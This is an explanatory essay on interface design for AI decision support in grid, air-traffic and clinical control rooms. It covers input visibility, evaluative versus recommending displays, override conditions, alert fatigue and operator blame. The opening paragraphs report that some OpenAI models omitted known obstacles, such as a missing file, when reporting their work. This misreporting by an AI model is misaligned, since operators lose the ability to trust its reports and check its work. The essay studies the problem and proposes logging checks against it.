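An AI assistant may not tell the operator when input data is missing. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reports that in two tests these models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra did. The system card for the new models, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, also describes them as more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. Added instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions.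 These findings don't measure how often an assistant in a control room would do the same, and finding out during live operation would be risky.

Filling gaps in the input data is often useful. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as using context to fill routine gaps and asking a question when the answer could change the outcome. A good colleague would do the same, but the model must judge which gaps are routine. Suppose a grid operator asks for a switching plan and the file with today's maintenance schedule won't open. The assistant may assume that yesterday's schedule still applies and write a plan that reads just as well as one based on the right data.

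It is worth instructing the model to report every gap in its input data, but the operator shouldn't have to depend on it to do so. The software around the model can record every file and data feed that the assistant requests, and whether each request succeeded. It can also keep a list of the inputs that a switching plan always requires, to catch any that the assistant never requests. The interface can then show "maintenance schedule: not read" above the plan, whether or not the plan mentions it.

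## Should the system recommend one action or compare several?

An operator who can see every input behind a recommendation may still know nothing about the options the system left out. Suppose the grid assistant suggests reducing generator 2's output, and the operator doubts that this will work in time. If they reject the suggestion, they have to find another remedy themselves, with less time left than when the alarm sounded.

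In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, the computer scientist Tim Miller (2023) criticises the usual design, in which the system recommends an answer and then justifies it. A physician needs to work out which disease explains the symptoms, but a recommended diagnosis changes the task to working out why the system chose that disease. The explanation may cover why the system preferred that disease to another, but not the evidence for the other. People then tend to fixate on the recommended answer, or distrust it and ignore the system.

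Miller's alternative is evaluative AI, which gives evidence for and against each option and leaves the choice to the person. Miller compares a system that recommends one action to a friend called Bluster, who always tells you what to do and why, even when unsure. Evaluative AI is like Prudence, a friend who asks what you are considering and points out its strengths and weaknesses. When Miller described the two friends at a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster, but the vote did not test which design leads to better decisions.

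The stronger support for evaluative AI comes from research on how experts decide. They use intuition to narrow a problem down to a few likely options, then look for evidence on each. Good experts look for evidence against each option as well as for it. Evaluative AI is meant to help with this search for evidence.

### Weighing evidence for each option

One way to calculate such evidence is called weight of evidence. For a hypothesis h and an observation e:

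weight = log₂ [P(e if h is true) ÷ P(e if h is false)]

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. Suppose, with invented figures, that an irregular border appears in 60% of melanomas and 15% of harmless moles. The ratio is 4, so the border has a weight of +2. An even colour appears in 20% of melanomas and 40% of harmless moles, a ratio of 0.5, so it has a weight of −1. If the two features are independent within each group, a mole with both has a total weight of +1, which doubles the odds of melanoma and raises a 10% chance to about 18%.

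A system that only gives a recommendation might label a mole "probably harmless". If it also shows how strongly each feature counts for or against that label, the physician can see that the mole's border counts against it and can examine the border. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents a web application of this kind, which shows positive and negative evidence for several skin cancer diagnoses.

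*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) tested the weight-of-evidence approach in experiments with people. Participants made more accurate decisions with it than with a recommendation or with an AI explanation alone, and they relied less on the system. But they were slightly more likely than the recommendation group to under-rely on the system by going without help that would have been right.

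### The same display with and without a recommendation

An experiment at the University of Western Australia points partly the other way. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) wanted to separate the effect of a recommendation from that of the information that usually comes with it. Participants chose the best uninhabited vehicle for each mission, much as in the 200-mission experiment described earlier. One group saw no additional information from the system, another saw a medium amount and a third saw a high amount. Everyone worked both with and without recommendations. Both the information and the recommendations were sometimes inaccurate.

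With recommendations, participants decided faster and more accurately, but they became worse at telling whether the system's information was accurate. The additional information sped up decisions and reduced workload, but it significantly improved accuracy only when accompanied by a recommendation. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* concludes that people examined the information more closely when they had no recommendation, as Miller would expect, but didn't make better choices as a result.

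Like redesign A, the recommendations raised accuracy without making people better at spotting errors, which is a poor trade-off wherever one missed error can cause an accident.

The two experiments used different tasks and displays, so they don't directly contradict each other. Le and colleagues replaced the recommendation with evidence sorted by hypothesis, while the Australian team removed it and left the rest of the display unchanged. Designers probably gain little by just deleting the recommendation from an existing screen.

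### GridOptions

GridOptions, the assistant in TenneT's control room, compares plans for a whole day. The plans consist of opening and closing couplers, the switches that join two busbars, which are the conductors that lines connect to inside a substation. Opening a coupler splits the substation electrically and sends power along other routes. These invented plans show what an operator has to weigh:

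| Plan | Highest line load if one element fails | Changes during the day | Hours outside the normal layout | Most couplers open at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal layout | 112% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 94% | 4 | 12 | 2 |
| B | 99% | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| C | 97% | 0 | 24 | 1 |
| D | 101% | 4 | 8 | 2 |

Nobody should choose plan D, because B is better in every column. Each of the others is better than the rest in some respect, so they are Pareto-optimal. Recommending A would mean judging that 5 percentage points of spare capacity are worth two more changes. An operator who knows that a crew will be working at one of the substations in the afternoon may well disagree.

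*GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes the first version of the tool, which covered nine substations in part of the Dutch 110-kilovolt grid. The software first uses a fast, simplified model to calculate the line loads for every permitted layout at every hour, both in normal operation and after a failure. It then keeps layouts that stay within the limits for long stretches, while making sure every hour has several to choose from.

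The software then joins these layouts into day plans. It scores each plan on five objectives, where lower is better: the line loads without a failure, the line loads with one, the number of times the layout changes, the number of open couplers and the amount of switching at each change. It weights and adds the scores as C = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w₅c₅, finds the plans with the lowest totals, and repeats this with many random sets of weights. The layout hardly changes in a plan made with a large weight on switching, but changes more often if the large weight is on load.

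This yields far too many plans, and many are nearly the same. The software groups them by the substations they use and picks a few good ones from each group, which leaves about 20 to 30. The more exact simulator that TenneT uses in operations then checks these. The method is a search without machine learning, which the developers suggest could speed it up.

The operator sees a table with a few rows for each plan, showing the highest loads, the number of substations to change and the number of open couplers for each hour. Yellow and red mark hours when values exceed warning thresholds. From the table, the operator can open the loads on individual lines and a drawing of the switches to change. In one example, changing two substations in the morning removed every overload but one. Simple plans often cut the load on congested lines by 10–20%.

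In the first deployment, TenneT's tool tested a fixed shortlist of plans against each day's forecast rather than giving operators a new set every day. Calculating new plans took too long, and operators have to understand an unfamiliar plan thoroughly before they can use it. The team revised the list perhaps once a month, after going through new plans with the operators. This gave operators somewhat less variety in exchange for plans they knew well.

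### How well does GridOptions work for operators?

Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, tested the tool with all eight senior operators who use it. Each worked through 11 small tasks, and nobody failed one. Four operators needed no help, two asked a question about the substation drawings, and two needed help more often. Trust in AI tools averaged 69 out of 100. Usability scored 92 and workload zero, but those scores come from only three operators, two of them chosen because they had done well on the tasks.

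The evaluation shows that operators can use the screen. It included no case in which the tool's plans were poor, so it doesn't show whether comparing plans helps operators reject a bad one.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues) classifies GridOptions as evaluative AI because the tool gives evidence for and against a range of options. GridOptions covers only half of Miller's idea, because Miller's Prudence comments on a person's own proposal, whereas operators cannot enter a plan in GridOptions and see how it compares. Koster observed the control room and found that operators compare the tool's options with their own judgement and test their own ideas in a separate system.

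A comparison is also less useful if good options are missing from the list. In *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning*, Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues (2026) developed a method at TenneT that finds every Pareto-optimal plan within set limits on switching and open couplers. On a very congested day in the Dutch grid, the method took less than three minutes once the line loads had been calculated. It found plans with little switching and no overloads that an evolutionary search, which improves plans by trial and selection, had missed. The study did not test GridOptions' own search, but the risk is general, since an operator comparing 25 plans can't tell that the best one is missing. The exact method also relies on the simplified model, so its plans still need checks for voltage and stability.

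Few other grid companies have reached this stage. NESO, Britain's electricity system operator, found that tools for rearranging the grid remain in test environments or give control rooms limited support, and that their interfaces are underdeveloped.

### Asking for the operator's judgement first

A designer can withhold the recommendation until the operator has given their own answer. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested this as one of three designs meant to make people think before they accept advice. According to Miller, the designs slightly reduced over-reliance, mainly by helping people disregard wrong recommendations. Overall task performance did not differ significantly, and participants liked these designs least. People who prefer an advisor that makes them think first might therefore not enjoy working with one all day.

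In the skin disease experiment by Xu and colleagues, too, answering first made people defer less but did not make them more accurate. A likely reason is that people who commit to an answer tend to keep it whether it is right or wrong. Having people answer first may still be worthwhile where accepting bad advice does much more harm than refusing good advice.

The answer an operator gives before seeing the system's recommendation can be short. A grid operator might only mark the substation they would change, which takes a few seconds and still gives them something to compare with the recommendation. The system should show the alarm immediately and hold back only the recommendation. Designers also need to watch for operators who learn to enter anything just to unlock it.

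### Advice that matches the operator's own strategy

Air traffic controllers often have several safe ways to separate two aircraft, and each controller has habits. Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2016), in *Strategic Conformance*, tested whether controllers prefer advice that matches their own habits. Sixteen controllers first resolved conflicts in a simulator. Later they faced disguised versions of the same conflicts, with advice presented as coming from an automated system. The advice was actually a replay of either the controller's own earlier solution or a colleague's different but workable one.

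The controllers accepted their own solutions more often, rated them higher and responded to them faster. But they also rejected some of their own solutions, so even a system that copied a person's habits perfectly would not always satisfy that person.

Because the colleagues' solutions also worked, the experiment tested acceptance rather than error detection. Matching could make errors harder to catch, because a system that copies a controller's habits also copies their blind spots. Matching makes most sense when the alternatives are equally safe and the choice is a matter of style. A comparison can include the operator's usual solution alongside others they might not have considered.

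### What a comparison costs

Comparing options takes time and effort. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) acknowledges that evaluative AI requires more thought and that people may prefer the ease of a recommendation. Reading 25 plans for 15 seconds each takes more than six minutes. That is acceptable the evening before, when TenneT's operators could wait an hour for the calculation, but not while a line is overheating. Sorting the list helps, but it effectively turns the top row into a recommendation.

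Comparing options without recommending one may also deprive operators of good advice. Suppose a system is right in 95 of 100 cases, while operators are right in 80 on their own and 90 with a comparison. With the comparison, they make ten errors, twice as many as if they had always followed the system. The comparison is better only if, on average, each of the system's errors would do more than twice as much harm as each of the operators'. This is possible, because a system can make mistakes that no trained person would, but a designer has to check whether it is true.

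### Which form suits which task?

Miller recommends evaluative AI for decisions that are infrequent and fairly important, when the person is accountable and has time to explore. Planning tomorrow's grid and making a difficult diagnosis in a stable patient both fit this well. Koster and colleagues go further for cases where weather forecasts disagree. They propose that the operator ask for plans for two different forecasts, then have the system test each plan against the other forecast to find one that works for both. When planning a few hours ahead, the operator could choose one substation change they consider sound and have the system search for a second to go with it.

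In an emergency, they propose settling quickly on a single plan. An incident that Koster observed shows why a list prepared in advance may not help. The load on one line rose to 120%, although the forecast had shown no congestion. The operator simulated two ways of rerouting the power, found neither sufficient, and isolated part of the grid as a stopgap. The cause was a facility producing 70 megawatts when its declared output was zero. GridOptions works from forecasts, so its plans would have been for a grid without this problem. A fast calculation from live data that gave one remedy and its projected outcome would have been more useful.

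A single recommendation also suits air traffic controllers who have a few minutes to resolve a conflict. When Valle and colleagues tested a prototype, controllers asked for the best solution. Asking operators for their judgement first suits tasks, such as reading a scan, where they can form an independent view before the deadline.

Some decisions recur too often for a person to weigh each one. Between January and May 2025, Swissgrid, which runs the Swiss transmission grid, turned a decision support tool into an "autopilot" (Swissgrid, 2026). The tool now selects and activates control energy, the reserve power that keeps supply and demand in balance, without waiting for approval. Operators no longer have to compare options all day, but they must supervise a system that acts by itself, which makes it harder to stay attentive and in practice.

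## What makes an override usable?

Operators who supervise an automatic system such as Swissgrid's need to be able to stop or correct it, and operators who receive recommendations need to be able to refuse them. To override a system is to refuse or replace its recommendation or action. Most systems allow overrides in some form, even if only through a "reject" button, but whether an override prevents harm depends on what the operator knows and can do at the time.

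### The conditions for an override

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that a person can oversee a system effectively only if they have the power to change the outcome, know enough about the situation, control their own actions and want to prevent the harm. In a control room, the operator must therefore notice the problem, know a better action, have the authority and working controls to carry it out, and have enough time for it to take effect.

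Suppose the grid assistant is about to switch substation 5 to relieve line 7, and the switch will overload line 12. The screen has to show the predicted load on line 12, because an operator who doesn't notice the problem has no reason to use the override. If the operator notices it but knows no other remedy, they can only block the switch, which leaves line 7 overloaded. The interface should therefore also show what will happen if nobody acts.

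Another operator may know that a reduction at generator 2 would work but need approval from a supervisor who is on the telephone. The controls can also fail. Sterz and colleagues call a broken stop button a "pseudo-option" because the person only seems to have a choice. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn that organisations create an illusion of control when they make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. Such people may also feel less involved. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice saw a weaker link between themselves and a drone crash.

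Operators need a way to reverse what the system has done as well as a way to stop it. Cutting off the electric trim, as the Ethiopian Airlines crew appear to have done, did not undo the movements MCAS had already made.

### The last time to decide

An operator can meet every other condition and still be too late. Mussi and colleagues define the last time to decide as the latest moment at which an action can start and still take effect before the deadline:

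last time to decide = deadline − lead time of the action

Suppose protective equipment will trip an overloaded line at 14:20 unless the load falls, and the recommended remedy needs 8 minutes to work, so the operator must decide by 14:12. The advice arrives at 14:05. The operator takes 3 minutes to read it and 3 minutes to check it against the state of the grid, which leaves one minute to decide.

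One minute is enough to approve the advice, but if the check shows that the advice is wrong, the operator has only that minute to find another remedy, check it and start it. The override is therefore no longer much use at 14:11, even though the "reject" button still works.

If a remedy must take effect by 14:20, one that takes 5 minutes to work can start as late as 14:15, which gives the operator four minutes to consider it. One that takes 12 minutes had to start by 14:08, when the operator had only just finished reading. A single countdown to 14:20 would not show these earlier deadlines, so the display should show the latest time to decide on each option.

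A designer can use the same sum to work out when the advice has to arrive. If finding and checking an alternative takes 6 minutes, the operator needs 12 minutes in all, and the advice must arrive by 14:00. If the system can't produce it that early, the designer can shorten the reading time or have the system prepare a second remedy along with the first.

The deadline is often uncertain. If the line could trip as early as 14:17, the operator should treat 14:09 as the limit, but they are still checking then. They also need to know what the system will do if they don't answer. Under management by consent it does nothing, whereas some systems proceed unless someone objects.

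The time available for a decision varies widely between jobs. Mussi and colleagues report that rail emergencies often require decisions within minutes, while air traffic supervisors can plan some sector changes one or two hours ahead. Those supervisors could easily fit in a six-minute check, but the same check could use up all the time a train dispatcher has.

### Six kinds of intervention

Operators can do more than accept or reject a recommendation. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) describes six levels of intervention, meaning temporary changes a person makes to an automated process. The examples below, adapted from Herrmann's, concern a system that predicts when pumps will fail and one that orders goods for a warehouse.

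| Level | Intervention | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pause or reject | A plant operator rejects a warning that a pump needs replacing |
| 2 | Take over in detail | A clerk changes the quantity and date of one order |
| 3 | Change data or thresholds for this case | The plant operator raises the pressure fluctuation at which the system warns about this pump |
| 4 | Explore what would happen | The plant operator checks whether the higher threshold would still have caught earlier pump failures |
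| 5 | Set rules for future cases | The clerk delays certain types of orders until a supplier has updated its warranties |
| 6 | Act across linked processes | A manager puts an order on hold until a court decides a similar case, and allows for the other deliveries that depend on it |

Herrmann ranks the levels from least to most mental effort, judged by how much planning each requires. He based the ranking on a theory of how people plan their actions and did not test it on operators. Plausibly, an operator with one minute left could pause a system or take over a familiar task but could not explore alternatives or set rules.

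Changing the data for one case is useful when the operator has information the system lacks. An air traffic controller who hears that a military zone has reopened could enter that fact and get new advice. If they could only reject the advice, they would have to find a solution alone. Herrmann also recommends letting people intervene separately in a system's sensing, decisions and actions. If the sensor on line 7 is stuck, a grid operator could exclude its reading and keep using the assistant for the rest of the grid.

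### Why interventions should end

Some truck drivers switch off their automatic brake assistant near motorway entrances because it brakes unexpectedly when cars merge closely in front. According to Herrmann, they sometimes forget to switch it back on. The proposed solution is a button that pauses the assistant for a set time. The assistant then switches back on automatically and signals that it is active again.

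Restarting a process after an emergency stop can be slow and expensive, so operators hesitate to press the button and either let a doubtful process run or find an unofficial workaround. They have less reason to hesitate if pausing is inexpensive and the system can resume at once.

Temporary changes also protect colleagues. A grid operator who comes on shift at 22:00 expects the assistant to use the normal limits. If someone on the previous shift raised a limit for one difficult hour and the change is still active, the new operator will misread every recommendation that depends on it. The screen should show everyone affected which changes are active, who made them and when they end. Operators should also be able to end a change early. Some actions, such as injecting a drug, can't be reversed, so the operator has to be able to intervene before the system takes them.

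The return to automatic operation can be dangerous. The trim switches on the 737 MAX's control wheel interrupted MCAS only briefly, and it resumed without a cockpit alert while the false sensor reading persisted. A safer design would warn operators shortly before the system resumes, let them extend the pause, and keep the function off while its sensors disagree.

Herrmann knows of no interface that offers all these kinds of intervention, so nobody has been able to test the whole idea, though parts of it exist. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes an alert about high blood pressure in kidney patients that physicians could postpone with "Remind me next visit". They postponed 14.6% of 1,243 alerts and overrode 59.6%. A tenth of the postponements were repeats, which could mean that the physician was waiting for a better moment or politely refusing.

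### How often do clinicians override alerts?

Hospitals have counted overrides for decades, mostly for software that warns physicians about risky prescriptions. Much of this software uses fixed rules rather than machine learning, but its users also have to choose whether to heed or dismiss a warning. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. A newer meta-analysis, *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), found an average override rate of 79.8% for warnings that two drugs may interact.

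Many of the overrides counted in these rates were correct. Reviewers in the studies that Poly and colleagues covered judged between 29.4% and 100% of them appropriate. Even among the 62 clinicians who overrode most often, *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* found that 68.2% of 496 sampled overrides were appropriate. But all five studies in Poly and colleagues' review that looked for harm found more adverse drug events after inappropriate overrides.

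In *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022) counted 4.4 million alerts over two and a half years at two Saudi hospitals in the same group. Physicians overrode 95.2% of them. For inpatients, the software produced 323 alerts for every 100 medications ordered. Four-fifths of all alerts warned of duplicate drugs, and a physician could set off several by combining tablets of different strengths for one dose of warfarin.

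Two pharmacists judged 32 of 37 sampled overrides of duplicate alerts appropriate, but only 16 of 37 overrides of alerts about newly recorded drug allergies. The overall figure of 79% appropriate is a poor estimate for the hospitals as a whole, because the researchers sampled similar numbers of most alert types even though allergy alerts are rare. The pattern fits alert fatigue, in which people who see too many useless warnings stop reading the important ones.

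A few badly designed alerts often cause many of the overrides. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 of about 1,500 interrupting alerts at the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital system, accounted for nearly half of all overrides. The worst appeared when physicians opened a patient's home medication list before the pharmacist had finished with it, and prompted them to verify the medications. Staff dismissed it 99% of the time.

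A logged override may not mean that the physician ignored the warning. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* points out that a physician may dismiss an alert while prescribing and later stop one of the drugs or order an ECG because of it.

An override rate means little unless we also know how good the advice is, as two machine-learning systems for detecting sepsis show. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, a 2025 review, reports that hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on alerts from one system, TREWS, within three hours than when they left them unaddressed. Clinicians chose which alerts to act on, so differences between the patients may explain part of this gap. With the other system, the Epic Sepsis Model, only 12% of alerts were for patients who had sepsis. A clinician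 who dismissed nine in ten of those alerts would usually be right, but dismissing as many from a more accurate system could lead to deaths.

### Taking over when automation fails

Taking over from a failed system is more demanding than dismissing an alert, which takes a second, because the operator has to do the system's work. Gaube and colleagues call taking over a handover, and note that it requires enough situation awareness to transfer control safely.

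All three crews who faced the MCAS fault had switches that could turn MCAS off, but only one landed safely. Three flights are too few to establish why the outcomes differed, but the two crashes show that a working switch may not be enough for a crew that doesn't know what is failing.

The TenneT operator who faced an overload missing from the forecast probably found it easier to take over, because operators there use their tool only for planning and still work out urgent remedies themselves.

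Mussi and colleagues call for clear notices when a system fails and for the ability to return to manual control. The notice also has to cover unfinished work. If the assistant fails halfway through a switching sequence, the operator needs to know which breakers have already moved before touching the others.

### When should there be limits?

People also override systems that are right. The intensive care physicians in the simulated ward stopped 83% of unsafe recommendations but also 29% of safe ones, and a third of the recommendations they saw were unsafe. If the same rates held for a system whose advice was unsafe in only 5% of cases, physicians reviewing 1,000 recommendations would stop about 42 of the 50 unsafe ones and about 276 of the 950 safe ones, or more than six safe ones for each unsafe one. They would probably stop fewer once they had learned to trust the system. Whether the overrides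 did more good than harm would depend on how dangerous the unsafe doses were and how badly the refusals affected patients.

Sterz and colleagues describe one way to limit an operator's choice. The system proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with at least a preset probability, such as 95%. If the set has a single answer, the system decides alone, and if it has several, a person chooses among them. On certain tasks, people restricted to the set were more accurate than people who could choose any answer. But at 95%, the right answer may be missing in up to one case in 20, and then even an expert who knows it can't select it. That might be acceptable for sorting photographs, but an operator in a control room would need a way to choose an answer outside the set.

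Another option is to require a second person's involvement in each override. In *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*, physicians could prescribe a contraindicated pair of drugs only after getting a password from a pharmacist. They still overrode 65.3% of the alerts. The rule ensured that a pharmacist explained the danger before each override, but the study had no comparison group without passwords, so it can't show whether the rule prevented any bad prescriptions.

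Limits on an override can also depend on the situation. Nurses can override a locked medicine cabinet to take a drug before a pharmacist has checked the prescription, which they need to do in an emergency. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a review of research on these cabinets, warns that routine use of this override removes a safety check. One proposal is to allow it only for certain medical reasons. But the review also lists late prescriptions, queues at the cabinet and confusion about the rules as causes of overrides, and a stricter lock would not fix these.

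The case for a firm limit is strongest when an override can do severe harm and the operator is unlikely to have information the system lacks. The case is weak when the limit relies on a measurement that could be wrong, because the operator may be the only one who can notice the error.

### Recording the reasons

Herrmann recommends that the system record each intervention and that operators note their reasons, so that developers can see when a repeated intervention calls for a permanent change. For example, if every driver interrupts the brake assistant at the same motorway entrance, someone should adjust the assistant.

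The comments clinicians type when they override an alert can reveal faults in the rule that triggered it. *Cranky comments*, by Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues, examined such comments at Partners HealthCare in Boston. Of the 282 rules that had produced alerts, 120 had at least ten comments. The study found that 62 of those 120 were broken and another 13 needed improvement, so the comments had exposed faults in more than a quarter of the 282 rules.

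One rule warned of low potassium in patients taking the heart drug digoxin, but clinicians complained that the potassium was normal. The alert appeared whenever the laboratory had entered a word, such as "hemolyzed", in place of a number. After the repair, the rule's weekly alerts fell from 977 to 474. The number of comments on a rule was a poor guide to whether it was faulty, but the share of irritated comments was a better one. Of the 20 rules with the largest share, 16 had faults, compared with about 12 expected in a random selection of 20. The maintenance team now gets the previous day's comments by email.

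Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center wrote 85,886 comments on alerts in a year, and a collection that large is hard to read. In *Why do users override alerts?*, Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 summarise the comments on eight alerts. Five experts rated its summaries at least as highly as those by two physicians.

Forcing people to give a reason works much less well. The software at the Saudi hospitals prompted for one at every override. Physicians picked "physician approved override", which explains nothing, 43% of the time and "no overridden reason selected" 38% of the time. Fewer than one override in 200 had a typed comment, and 68% of those comments were meaningless, such as "Gjgfh". *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design*, a review, reports that requiring a reason doesn't seem to make people heed more warnings either. It found an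 apparent benefit only from tailoring alerts to the roles of physicians and pharmacists.

Recording overrides can also discourage justified ones. If accepting advice takes one click and rejecting it takes thirty seconds of typing, a busy operator has a reason to accept. The pressure grows if managers count overrides against staff or if operators expect blame for a refusal that turns out badly. Herrmann thinks many employees will dare to reject a system's output only if their organisation backs them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that overriding not harm people's careers where managers measure throughput, and that people document their reasons for agreeing as well as for disagreeing. Asking for a reason every time would probably produce more meaningless entries like "Gjgfh", so it seems better to review a sample of both acceptances and overrides.

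When an operator overrides the advice, the software can automatically save the advice, the input data and the time remaining. The operator could then choose from a few reasons that each point to a different fix, such as "input wrong", "system lacks information", "better option available" and "no time to check", and add details after the event. If operators often choose "no time to check", the advice is arriving too late, and developers should look at that before changing anything else.

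## What do autonomy and dignity ask of the interface?

An employer could provide everything described so far, from visible input data to a usable override, purely to prevent accidents. Operators also have claims to autonomy and dignity as people, and some of these claims hold even when meeting them does not improve safety.

Operator autonomy is the capacity of operators to form and act on their own judgement at work. The philosopher Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that autonomy requires suitable mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. A grid operator who has forgotten how to reroute power lacks the ability. One who can only press "approve" lacks the options, and one whose interface covertly steers them toward the company's cheapest plan lacks the independence.

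Dignity is a person's standing as someone to whom others owe reasons and respect. Immanuel Kant wrote in 1785 that we must never treat people merely as means. Every employer uses people as means, and can do so without breaking this rule, as when a railway pays a dispatcher to route trains. But a company that keeps a dispatcher at the desk only to sign for the system's decisions comes close to treating that person merely as a means.

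Engineers also call a machine autonomous when it acts without approval, but we can infer little from that about the operator's autonomy. A pilot who chooses when to engage the autopilot keeps a good deal of autonomy while the aircraft flies itself. A nurse has very little if the hospital punishes every refusal to follow the system's advice, even if the system can only make recommendations.

Patients and passengers have dignity too, and they have a claim to a competent decision and often to an explanation of it. An interface that serves the operator usually serves them as well, since a physician who understands the system's advice can both judge it and explain it to the patient. But when the operator's judgement is worse than the system's, the operator's autonomy conflicts with the claim of patients and passengers to a competent decision.

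### Reasons that an operator can contest

Respect for operators means giving them a chance to challenge the system's judgments. If the grid assistant rejects an operator's own plan, it should give a reason they can dispute, such as "Line 12 would reach 104% at 18:00", rather than only "Score: 0.42". The operator could then challenge the prediction, perhaps because they know that a factory on that line will shut at 17:00.

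The operator then needs a place to enter that fact and needs to receive a response, such as a new calculation or, for a recurring fault, a reply from the people who maintain the system. The Boston clinicians who typed that their patients' potassium was normal were right to contest the alert, but it kept appearing until somebody repaired the rule.

Respecting operators' autonomy and dignity means giving them a chance to contest the system's advice, whether or not explanations help them catch errors, which is still in doubt after the experiments. An operator with one minute left has no time to do this, so the chance has to come in the review afterwards.

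### Authority that matches responsibility

Economists distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. The operator who had one minute left to decide about the overloaded line had formal authority but hardly any real authority. In *From Automation to Augmentation*, Espinal Maya (2026) applies this distinction to workplaces that use AI and argues that the allocation of decision authority largely determines whether AI helps workers. The argument rests mostly on theory, because only 14 of the 120 papers Espinal Maya examined had direct evidence on that allocation.

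There is also little evidence on how operators experience this. The University of York's *1.3.1 Validation of safety requirements*, in its guidance on a self-adjusting drug pump, describes clinicians as feeling responsible for their patients and wanting to remain in control. But it gives this as an example of what designers might hear from hospital staff, and reports no study.

Fear of having to defend a decision to reject an AI's advice can push clinicians to accept it, as Allan Tucker, a professor of AI, points out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*.

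An employer should therefore hold operators responsible only for decisions they had the time, information and power to make differently. If the advice arrives too late for the operator to check it properly, the employer can either deliver it earlier or accept responsibility for the outcome.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the term for a person who had limited control over an automated system but is blamed when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation. The name comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

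In 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water drained away. No instrument showed the operators directly how much was left. They inferred the amount from a tank that stayed full, concluded there was too much water, and shut off the backup pumps. More than a third of the core melted. A *Los Angeles Times* headline read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but the headline left out the designers of the control room and the managers who had ignored earlier trouble with clogged filters.

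Thirty years later, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, and the aircraft lost the protections that normally prevent a pilot from stalling it. A pilot raised the nose, and the aircraft stalled. When the angle of attack reached 41 degrees, the computer classed the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. All 228 people on board died.

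American news reports focused on the pilots. Airbus had already begun replacing that type of sensor but had not yet done so on this aircraft. Elish also blames the way regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot meets the standard if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so when the takeover goes wrong, only the pilot seems to have failed.

Operators don't always get the blame. The Therac-25, a radiation machine, gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s while its screen showed the technician that it had delivered no dose. The press blamed the computer. Elish suggests this was because investigators had months to find the cause before the story became public, and because the technicians had no way of seeing the fault.

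A warning that the operator has no time or power to act on may do nothing for safety and still make the operator easier to blame, because the record will show that the system warned them. For example, a hospital whose system shows one important alert among a hundred useless ones can later cite that alert to blame a clinician who missed it.

Better records would make it harder to blame the wrong person. If the log of the overloaded line contained only "14:11 operator approved switch", a reader would assume that someone had considered the plan and agreed with it. A fuller log would record that the advice arrived at 14:05 with a deadline of 14:12, that the screen showed no predicted load for line 12, and that the assistant had not read the maintenance schedule. It would also identify who chose the warning thresholds and who had switched off any safety function.

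That last item mattered in 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Uber's software had misclassified her, and the safety features Volvo had built into the car were off whenever that software was driving. The local police chief said early on that Uber was probably not at fault, and didn't rule out charges against the safety driver, whose job was to take over in an emergency.

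The operator should have access to the whole log and be able to add their own account. During the event, the interface can also show who is in control, which protections are active and what the system has just handed back. These measures give the operator evidence to reply with if a company or newspaper blames them because they were the nearest person, though they can't prevent that blame.

### Meaningful work and four kinds of support

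Employers often automate whatever a machine can do and leave people the rest, usually monitoring. Mussi and colleagues argue that the division of work should not depend only on whether a person or a machine performs each task better. The tasks left to people must together form a sensible role, with a purpose they understand and feedback on the results. They suggest, for example, the role of a director, who gives instructions to several AI agents and so remains active even when the agents do most of the work.

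Both that paper and the framework by Leyli-abadi and colleagues come from AI4REALNET, a European research project on power grids, railways and air traffic. The framework describes four ways an interface can support a person's thinking. The examples in the table are invented.

| Kind of support | What the assistant does | Example |
|---|---|---|
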